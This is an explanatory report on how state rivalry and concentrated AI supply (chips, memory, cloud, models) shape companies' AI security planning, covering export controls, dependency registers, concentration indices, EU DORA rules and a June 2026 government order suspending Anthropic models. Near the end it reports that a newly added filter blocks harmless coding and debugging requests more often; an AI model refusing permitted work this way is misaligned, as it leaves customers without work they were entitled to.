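# How rivalry between states and concentrated AI power affect companies' AI security decisions

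## How state rivalry and concentration reach a company

Companies that use artificial intelligence rarely own much of what makes it work. A bank that answers customers' letters with an AI system typically rents the model from a developer. The developer runs the model on specialised chips in its own data centres or a cloud operator's, and a few manufacturers in East Asia make most of those chips. Anything outside the company that the system needs to keep working is a dependency, and dependencies can fail for reasons unrelated to hackers or faulty code.

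One such reason is politics. The governments of the United States and China both treat AI as a strategic asset. The United States has tightened controls on sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and China controls exports of refined rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. These controls also affect companies outside the dispute because AI supply is concentrated in a few suppliers, or in suppliers under one government. When there are only one or two chipmakers, an order from one government can determine whether a product ships, whereas it would be a nuisance if there were a hundred interchangeable chipmakers across thirty countries.

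### The layers of AI supply

| Layer | What it provides | Who leads | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Plans for the processors that train and run models | Nvidia, with Google and Amazon some way behind | United States |
| Fabrication | Manufacture of the designed chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory: stacked memory chips mounted close to the processor | SK hynix and Samsung | South Korea |
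| Cloud | Computing power for rent over a network | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | United States |
| Model | The trained AI system itself | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; Chinese developers follow | United States, then China |
| Application | A product built on a model, such as a coding assistant | No single leader | Varies with the vendor |

Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 and China produced 35, according to the same chapter. The Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung took more than four fifths of revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second quarter of 2026, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share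 Reaches 33%* (2026). Most of the rest went to the American company Micron.

American export law can cover an American-designed chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, so the US government has some control over several layers of the supply chain where the leading company is foreign. Chip manufacturing also has little spare capacity, so a customer that loses its place in the queue may wait a long time for another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in May that manufacturing was becoming the binding constraint on how fast AI companies could add computing power.

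### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) offer a theory of what governments can do with a supply like this. They begin with the 2018 American sanctions on Iran, many of which fell on foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. They attribute the United States' power over such firms to the shape of economic networks.

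A network consists of nodes, such as banks or servers, and the ties between them. In many networks, a few nodes have far more ties than the rest. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that are already busy, because a service is more useful when others use it and the operators of busy nodes learn faster. Over time, most traffic passes through a handful of hubs, and no single user can change that by leaving. Businesses build hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it for its own ends.

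Farrell and Newman distinguish two such uses. Under the "chokepoint effect", the state cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it. Under the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few watchers can observe everyone, the state reads what passes through the hub. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. As long as the United States and its allies agreed, they could both monitor it and shut others out. On the internet, the United States achieved only the panopticon effect. Through the PRISM programme it could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners, but it had no comparable legal means of making them cut other countries off.

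That contrast points to the theory's conditions. The network must have few hubs, unlike the world oil market, which has too many sellers to offer a single point of control. The state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hubs, and domestic institutions that can give orders to the hubs' owners. The European Union had SWIFT's headquarters on its territory but could not direct it as Washington directed banks, because it lacked an agency like the US Treasury's sanctions office. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

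AI chips meet most of these conditions, but the last fits awkwardly because design, fabrication and memory fall under three governments. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, concluded that the success of American chip controls would depend on either allies' ability to impose their own or American rules that apply in allied territory, because existing international arrangements are too slow and rigid.

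Farrell and Newman's analysis also fits chips less closely because they studied messaging services, which stop working as soon as someone disconnects the user. A company that loses its chip supplier keeps the chips it has already installed. Chip controls therefore mainly limit growth and replacement, while losing a cloud service or a rented model affects the company immediately.

The theory is about states, but a company should read it a little more widely. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which any "actor" exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A dominant chipmaker or model developer has some of this power over its customers, even without government backing.

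The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that dependence in a globalised economy runs both ways, that there are several possible hubs, and that lopsided networks even out with time. Farrell and Newman replied that important networks had become more centralised. Their reply fits AI's chip layers better than its model layer, where China is a real second source. Keohane and Nye were right that dependence runs both ways, at least between the two great powers, since China has a hold on rare earths and America has one on chips. That may restrain the two governments, but either one can interrupt the supply of a company that buys from both countries.

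The main objection is that using a chokepoint weakens it, because others start to build around it. Farrell and Newman accept this. They note that China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States moved in 2018 to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm, and they expect the most serious damage to American power if allies defect. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) describes the same pattern in newer cases. After seeing the 2014 sanctions on Russia, China launched its own cross-border payment system in 2015, and about 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now take part. European governments are paying for "sovereign clouds" beyond American reach, although Washington has not yet weaponized the position of its four big cloud operators, which hold over 70% of the world market.

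How quickly a target can work around a restriction depends on the product. Fishman counts something as a true chokepoint only if one country or a group of close allies has a near monopoly, buyers cannot find a substitute in the short term, and closing it hurts the target much more than the country that closes it. Medical masks did not meet the second condition. The United States bought about three quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of one common type. Rare earths are harder to replace quickly, because a mine typically takes nine years to reach production. Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85% (Stanford HAI measured total computing capacity, not market share), and a rival needs access to advanced fabrication as well as a good design.

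The objection is therefore strong as a forecast about American power, but it offers buyers little reassurance, because a factory that opens in the 2030s can't help a company with a delivery due in the spring.

### How an export control works

Washington can restrict chip exports through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain countries, companies or people. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president standing authority to control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system.

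An exporter checks what the item is and whether it appears on the control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Any of these can make a licence necessary, and BIS then grants it, refuses it or attaches conditions. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations to which controlled items may not go without a licence. An engineer who releases controlled technology to a foreign colleague may be making a "deemed export", even if both work in the same American office.

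Putting a technology on the control list is much less restrictive than banning its export. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 97.9% of the $22.6 billion in listed American technology that went to China in 2020 needed no licence. Advanced AI chips are the relevant exception, and the questions about the item and the recipient have become quite technical for them.

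Export rules for chips rely heavily on total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include Nvidia's H200 (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). Exporters were much less likely to get a licence for such chips before that change. Another chip rule followed in November.

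Whether a sale of advanced chips needs a licence can depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports BIS guidance that requires a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A sale to a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary therefore needs a licence even if the chips never leave Singapore.

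BIS can change these controls by publishing a rule that binds everyone who deals in the item, or by privately sending an "is-informed letter" to one company. In the letter, BIS tells the company that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk, which is enough to create a licence requirement for that company. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), BIS appears to have used such letters in April 2025, when Nvidia and AMD announced new licence requirements on chips for China. The chips included Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the earlier limits.

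Is-informed letters can arrive before any rule does and can cover items that are not on the control list, but they are hard on those who do not receive one. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that the letters do not treat all companies equally. A buyer further down the supply chain may learn of a letter only when the supplier announces it or a delivery does not arrive.

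Public guidance falls between a general rule and a letter to one company. American law forbids companies to service or otherwise deal with goods that they know someone exported illegally. BIS once published a list of aircraft flights that had probably broken the rules, and companies that serviced those planes afterward could no longer claim they didn't know. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) compares this to a letter addressed to a whole industry. A company can therefore be treated as knowing about a violation even if it never read BIS's announcement.

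### Closed and open-weight models

At the model layer, a supplier's power depends largely on where the model's weights are. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers remote access, so they send their requests over a network to the developer or to a cloud operator. The developer can withdraw the model, replace it, refuse to serve a country or a customer, and, depending on the contract, keep records of what customers ask. A government that can give the developer orders can therefore use both effects Farrell and Newman describe, cutting off access and gathering information. Customers also know little about the models they use. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training data volume of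 several of their largest systems.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a copy on its own machines can keep using it whatever happens to the developer, and the developer does not see the requests. But a government can still make using the model unlawful, updates can stop, and the company needs chips, so it still depends on the hardware layers. If it runs the model on a rented cloud, it depends on the cloud operator instead of the developer, and both may be under the same government. Most developers who publish weights also keep the training data private, so a buyer can test what the model does but cannot check how it came to do it.

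### Five channels to a company

Rivalry and concentration reach a company that uses AI in five main ways.

- It can lose access to a model, a cloud service or a chip, as happened in June 2026 with the suspension of models from Anthropic.
- It can face shortages and higher prices because larger buyers have reserved the supply: SK hynix disclosed long-term agreements with 14 major customers in October 2026, along with an operating margin of 80%, as reported by Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*.
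- It can become legally liable for what a customer or partner does, since BIS (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models may itself need a licence where it could serve Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes.
- It can come under attack from hackers who serve a state, like those who opened a floodgate at a Norwegian dam for four hours in April 2025, for which Norway's spy chief blamed Russia.
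- Its supplier can face political demands, as when President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia might sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, a case that the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) takes up.

One decision can affect companies in several of these ways at once. The licence requirements of April 2025 cut off Chinese customers' supply of H20 chips. Miller & Chevalier expected them also to bring closer scrutiny of shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, where buyers would usually face liability and paperwork. Political demands are the hardest to see from outside because the supplier and government can settle them privately, and the customer sees only the result, such as a changed price, a new contract term or a request for identity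 documents. Demands for customers' data are also political demands, and they are the most ordinary form of the panopticon effect.

### Whether companies have changed their plans

The largest recent survey on this question is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), produced with Accenture. The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025 and had 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries. They included 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives, but also academics, public officials and people from civil society, so not all the answers come from companies.

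The Forum asked, "Has your organization's cybersecurity strategy evolved because of geopolitical volatility?" In the 2026 edition, 66% answered yes, including 91% of organisations with more than 100,000 employees. The Forum stresses the fall from 93% in 2023, which it attributes to the end of a first wave of adjustment after the turmoil of 2022. However, the share fell to 87% in 2024 and 59% in 2025 before rising in 2026.

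Respondents could report several changes, and 36% said they were paying more attention to intelligence on state-backed attackers, 33% had closer contact with government agencies or information-sharing groups, and 21% had a bigger security budget. For geopolitical reasons, 19% had changed vendors or were changing them, and 14% had stopped operating in certain countries. Changing vendors was less common than monitoring threats, which may be sensible because the Forum warns that moves to new suppliers and data hosts often outpace security checks on them.

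These figures are weak evidence about AI. The question is about cybersecurity strategy in general, its wording already names the cause, and "evolved" covers changes as small as a newsletter subscription and as large as a new data centre. When the Forum asked separately what organisations consider in planning for cyber risk, 64% chose politically motivated attacks and 18% chose dependence on undersea cables. The options did not include a government order that removes a supplier. The fieldwork also ended eight months before the Anthropic suspension, and some of the 81% who had not changed vendors may since have had reason to reconsider.

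## Mapping what the company depends on

A company that wants to reconsider its AI vendors first has to know who they are, including the ones it has no contract with. Haefner (2026), in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, complains that too many executives choose models without asking who ultimately controls them. Companies can ask this using a dependency register, a table that lists every supplier behind every AI system, the governments that could interfere, and how the company would respond if they did.

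### The dependency register

The person who compiles the register should start from the systems people use and work outward to the suppliers.

1. List the AI systems by what they do for the business, such as drafting replies to customers. Note what happens if each one stops for an hour, a day or a month.
2. Name the suppliers behind each system. These are the model's developer, the cloud operator, the maker of the chips and any embedded supplier, meaning a company whose AI sits inside software bought from someone else. For the model, record the exact version and whether it is closed or open-weight. For the cloud, record the region.
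3. Find each supplier's ultimate parent and where it has its headquarters.
4. Write down every government that can give the supplier orders.
5. Name the substitutes. Record whether anyone has tested them and which governments they answer to.
6. Estimate the time needed to replace the supplier, and say where the estimate comes from.
7. Give each row an owner and a date, and check it again when the supplier changes hands, retires a model or moves to another cloud.

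The fourth step takes the most thought, because most suppliers are subject to more than one government. Suppose a company rents Nvidia chips in Frankfurt from the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud operator. Germany has authority over the building and Ireland over the subsidiary. The United States has authority over the parent, and its export rules can also cover the chips. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. A register that listed only Germany for this supplier would be misleading because it would omit Irish and American authority.

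Estimates of replacement time are usually too optimistic. Switching a program to a different model may take an afternoon, but the company then has to rewrite its instructions for the new model, check the quality of the answers, repeat the security review and perhaps tell customers where their data now goes. The register should distinguish times measured in a drill from those suggested by a vendor's salesperson, because the measured times are more reliable.

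The register should also record the nationality and location of staff and users, because controls can depend on either. American rules on deemed exports depend on a foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and they exempt US green card holders. They also apply abroad, so a Dutch firm that shares controlled American chip technology with a Chinese engineer in its Amsterdam office may need a US licence. Ordinary use of a chatbot does not normally raise this problem, but suppliers can refuse service based on a customer's country or ownership.

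Nationality is sensitive information, and an employer that uses it in hiring decisions may break discrimination law. The personnel department can keep the names and supply only counts for the register. A count such as "eleven of the forty people who run this system are not EU or US citizens" is enough to show whether the team could carry on if a supplier had to exclude some of its members.

### Who supplies each layer

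Market shares help fill in the column for substitutes, since they show whether a realistic alternative exists. They are easy to misread because a supplier's share can vary widely depending on what the analyst counted.

**Cloud.** Amazon took 26% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Such estimates include rented computing power, rented platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*. Much of that spending is unrelated to AI. The four big American operators' combined share is 65%, somewhat below Fishman's figure of 70%. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI,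 entered the top ten for the first time, so a company may now find the same name in its cloud column and its model column.

**Business use of models.** Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27%, and Google 21%. The estimate is a year old, and these shares change fast. The same firm put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023. Because the estimate measures spending, it also gives little weight to open-weight models that companies run on their own machines.

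**Chip fabrication.** TSMC earned 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to estimates in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover all chips, including the simple ones in household appliances. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecasts a lower share for TSMC in 2026, 44%, because IDC's market definition also includes packaging and companies that manufacture their own designs.

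Neither figure isolates the chips that AI needs. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts about 90% of the world's advanced chip production in Taiwan. That share measures dependence on a place, which is what matters in an earthquake or a blockade, more than dependence on any one firm. Cambou (2026) argues in *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry* that the usual figures often understate TSMC's dominance in the newest generation of chips because analysts disagree about what "advanced" means.

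Chips of the 7-nanometre generation and finer brought in 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. That is a share of TSMC's own sales, and it is close to the 72.5% market share only by coincidence.

**Lithography machines** print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), though the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell older types. DIGITIMES reports that export controls limit China's access to EUV machines, which chipmakers need for production below 5 nanometres. It adds that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has reportedly reached about 7 nanometres with older equipment. Few companies that use AI will ever buy lithography machines, but they belong in the register as a note beside the chips. A new chip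 factory in Arizona or Japan reduces dependence on Taiwan but not on ASML.

SK hynix had 50% of **high-bandwidth memory** revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of this memory in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein made the estimate indirectly, from regional export statistics.

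A buyer should also check whether a market-share figure covers high-bandwidth memory or all DRAM, the broader class of working memory. Counterpoint Research puts Samsung first in the DRAM market with 38% and gives the Chinese maker CXMT 10%. But CXMT does not appear among the suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, so a buyer who copied the DRAM shares into the register would wrongly record it as an alternative source of that memory.

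### Measuring concentration

A company with three suppliers may depend on one of them for nearly everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index puts a number on this. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier gives the maximum of 10,000, while ten equal suppliers give 1,000. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones, so adding a second supplier with a tiny share barely changes the result. Competition authorities use the index to judge mergers, and the American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same concentration, which is easier to picture.

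A hypothetical European payments company splits its model use among three American developers, with 60% going to A, 25% to B and 15% to C. The index is 60² + 25² + 15² = 3,600 + 625 + 225 = 4,450. That is equivalent to about 2.2 equal suppliers, which doesn't look bad for a modest-sized firm.

The result changes if the company groups the same shares by government. All three developers are American, so the United States has 100% and the index is 10,000, the same as for a single supplier. Both results are correct. Grouping by developer shows the company's exposure to one developer going bankrupt or having a bad outage, while grouping by government shows its exposure to something that affects all three at once, such as an order from Washington.

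The market shares above give the same kind of comparison for whole layers. The figures for cloud and models are minimums, because the published shares leave out some small suppliers.

| Layer and period | Index by supplier | Index by home government |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 | 1,360 | 6,340 |
| Business spending on models, 2025 | 2,770 | 7,740 |
| Contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 | 5,350 | 6,200 |
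| High-bandwidth memory, second quarter of 2026 | 3,910 | 7,210 |
| EUV lithography machines | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Grouping suppliers by country more than quadruples the index for cloud, which appears to be the most competitive layer when companies are counted separately. The grouping makes little difference in contract chipmaking, because one company already has most of the market. The last column probably understates American influence, since it counts TSMC as purely Taiwanese and ASML as purely Dutch, even though American export rules can reach both companies' products.

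A serious weakness of the index for this purpose is that it depends only on shares, so it ignores how long a replacement takes and how much damage a failure would do. A system with 2% of the company's model use may check payments against sanctions lists, and the company could not lawfully operate for long without it. The index is best used to quickly find rows that deserve attention.

### How maps go wrong

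The payments company calculated its 60/25/15 split from its invoices. A proper search of its systems finds two that do not appear on the invoices.

| System | Share of invoiced use | Model | Runs on | Governments | Best substitute | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service assistant | 60% | Developer A, closed | Cloud X, Irish region | US, Ireland | Developer B's model, untested | 3 months |
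| Summaries of disputed payments | 25% | Developer B, closed | Cloud X, Irish region | US, Ireland | Developer A's model, tested | 2 weeks |
| Coding assistant | 15% | Developer C, closed | Developer C's data centres | US | Developer A's coding tool, untested | 1 week |
| Identity checks | None | Developer A, inside a German vendor's software | Cloud X, chosen by the vendor | Germany, US | Another vendor, untested | 9 months |
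| Sorting merchants by trade | None | Chinese open-weight model | The company's own servers | China, US (chips) | Another open-weight model, tested | 1 month |

The first mistake concerns the two largest systems. The company regarded developers A and B as backups for each other, but it reaches both through Cloud X. When its invoiced use is grouped by cloud, the split is 85% to 15% and the index is 7,450, equivalent to about 1.3 suppliers. The mistake becomes obvious when both models fail in the same minute. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia region disrupted Snapchat, Signal and Perplexity's AI search together, though few of their users would have thought they were connected. The company could find the mistake earlier by looking for the same region name in both systems' settings, or for charges for both models on one cloud bill. It could also block Cloud X in a test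 environment and see what still runs.

The company's reliance on developer A for identity checks is harder to find. The company buys the checks from a German software firm, pays a German invoice and sees only traffic to German servers in its network logs, but the software firm sends the documents to developer A. The team may find this out when the checks stop during an outage at a developer it thought had nothing to do with them. It may also find out earlier, from the list of subcontractors that EU data protection law obliges a vendor to disclose if they handle personal data on a customer's behalf. Vendors add AI to existing products through routine updates, so an answer given at the time of purchase goes out of date. If the checks add a fifth to the company's total model use, developer A's real share is two thirds and the index by supplier is about 5,030.

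If a data analyst downloads a free Chinese model and starts using it, the company's accounts won't show it. Companies find such models by searching network logs for visits to model libraries such as Hugging Face, scanning servers for very large files and searching their own code for model names. Companies that don't search tend to learn about the model when an important customer asks whether they use Chinese AI, after someone in sales has already said no.

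This last row also shows how the index can mislead. Counting the Chinese model would lower the company's concentration by government, because some of the work now goes to a model from outside the United States. But customer service would be as exposed as before, because a model that sorts merchants by trade can't answer customers' letters. The company should therefore calculate the index separately for each group of systems whose suppliers could replace one another.

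### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The payments company is legally required to do much of this work under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA covers a wide range of financial firms, from banks and insurers to crypto-asset providers. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, any outside company that provides these firms with cloud computing, software or data analytics counts as a technology provider under the act. A company that rents out an AI model fits that description.

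Each firm must keep a register of information on all its contracts for technology services and mark those that support "critical or important functions". The official templates cover much of the same information as the dependency register. The firm records the provider's ultimate parent, the countries where the provider stores and processes data, and the chain of subcontractors behind important services. For those services, it also records how easily it could replace the provider, whether it has an exit plan and whether it has identified an alternative.

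Before signing a contract for an important service, the firm must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on that provider or on closely connected ones. This tests for concentration by supplier, so a firm that relies on three unconnected American developers could pass. If a provider is outside the EU, the firm must also weigh how the law works in that provider's country. Free downloads are another gap, because the register covers contracts for services and would probably leave out the analyst's Chinese model.

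The exit plans apply to services that support critical or important functions. The firm must be able to leave the provider without interrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm will move its data and services to them. The contract must also give the firm a transition period in which the provider keeps providing the services.

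A contractual transition period protects a company less against political risk than against a commercial dispute. If a government forbids the provider to serve the company, the provider may be unable to honour that period lawfully. The company should therefore test at least one exit assuming that service stops without notice and that it has to recover its data from its own copies.

DORA also brings the largest providers under direct European supervision. The European Banking Authority, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the insurance and pensions authority EIOPA share this work. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they began by collecting the registers that financial firms keep. Each firm's map of its own providers therefore contributes to a map of the whole sector that no single firm could draw.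 The authorities then assessed how much disruption a provider's failure would cause and how hard the provider would be to replace, among other factors listed in PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

They designated 19 providers on 18 November 2025:

- Cloud and business software: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and IBM.
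- Data centres and telecommunications: Equinix, Digital Realty's InterXion, Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange.
- Technology services: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services.
- Financial data and systems: Bloomberg, FIS and the data business of the London Stock Exchange Group.

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each provider. It can demand information, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If a provider does not cooperate with its requests or inspections, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. As a last resort, national authorities can tell financial firms to suspend or end their use of a provider. Financial firms can keep using a designated provider from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within a year.

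At least ten of the 19 have American parent companies, and the overseers cannot cancel a US government order to one of them. The list contained no company whose main business is developing AI models, so the overseers reach most models only indirectly, through clouds such as Amazon's and Microsoft's that resell access to them. A payments company that buys directly from a specialist developer has to check that developer itself.

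## When a government or supplier cuts off a model

Companies have reason to plan for a supplier that stops without notice. Customers of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, lost service this way on the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, and most of them waited nineteen days to get it back.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. He asked leading developers to volunteer their strongest models for government cybersecurity tests before public release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

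On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter that took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was switching off both models for every customer worldwide.

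The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use that model again, but Fable 5 stayed off. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Customers who wanted to replace Fable 5 therefore could not simply buy the newest model from Anthropic's main rival.

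The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

This was a mild case for most companies. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most customers could go back to the older model they had used the week before. The same order against a model they had relied on for a year would do much more damage, because they would have fitted their instructions and quality checks to it, and the developer might have retired its predecessor.

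Some customers may have depended on Fable 5 without knowing it. Many programs request a model by an alias, a name such as "latest" that the model's developer points at its newest release. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for this reason. A company whose software followed an alias could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone deciding to, and found out when its requests failed on 12 June.

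Customers also got back a slightly different service. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8. A company that used Fable 5 for programming therefore had reason to repeat its quality tests in July.

### Why an order about foreigners disabled the models for everyone

Anthropic's explanation is that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A developer usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these shows citizenship, so the developer can't tell a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American colleague.

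Anthropic knows even less about people who use the model inside another company's product, because their requests all arrive from that company's servers under one account. If the identity-check vendor in the earlier payments example had used Fable 5, Anthropic would have seen only a German software firm, not the staff or merchants behind it. The letter took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to check users' passports, and it could have committed a violation with each foreign user it continued to serve.

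Other developers would probably face the same problem, so an order about foreigners could interrupt service even for a company with only American staff.

Knowing who uses a model may still help a company regain access to it. The government had approved the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Anthropic described them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. A company of that kind would have had a better case for early access if it already had a list of who used the model and from where than if it had to start compiling one in mid-June.

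### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that BIS enforces. That section allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

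Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that earlier "is informed" letters to chip companies usually concerned particular buyers. None had covered every foreigner, and such a broad control is hard to reconcile with section 744.22. The risk that Chinese military intelligence might use Fable 5 is a reason to control access from China and to look for disguised Chinese users elsewhere. It is a weaker reason to require a licence for a Canadian who drafts legal documents. The government could answer that a spy can easily pose as a Canadian. That is true, but the same argument could be used to extend any control on one country to all countries.

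The other legal objection is that using a model over a network may not be an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. The user sends a request and gets an answer, and the software stays where it is. Companies across the industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

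A pending bill is only indirect evidence that an agency lacks a power, since legislators sometimes codify powers an agency already has. BIS had also begun to move away from the old position in 2025, when it warned about access to chips for training models. Mayer Brown reads the letter more narrowly, as reflecting BIS's concern about what these particular models can produce. If a model writes working attack code for a foreign user, the user has arguably received controlled technology, and the old opinions would not protect the developer. This reading is easier to defend, but it supports controls on certain answers better than a ban on all use.

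Treating the model itself as controlled "technology" is also a problem because the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. An earlier rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only model weights.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer whose software drafts and manages legal cases, took these arguments to court. It was building Fable 5 into its product and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports its argument that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. The company also argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5.

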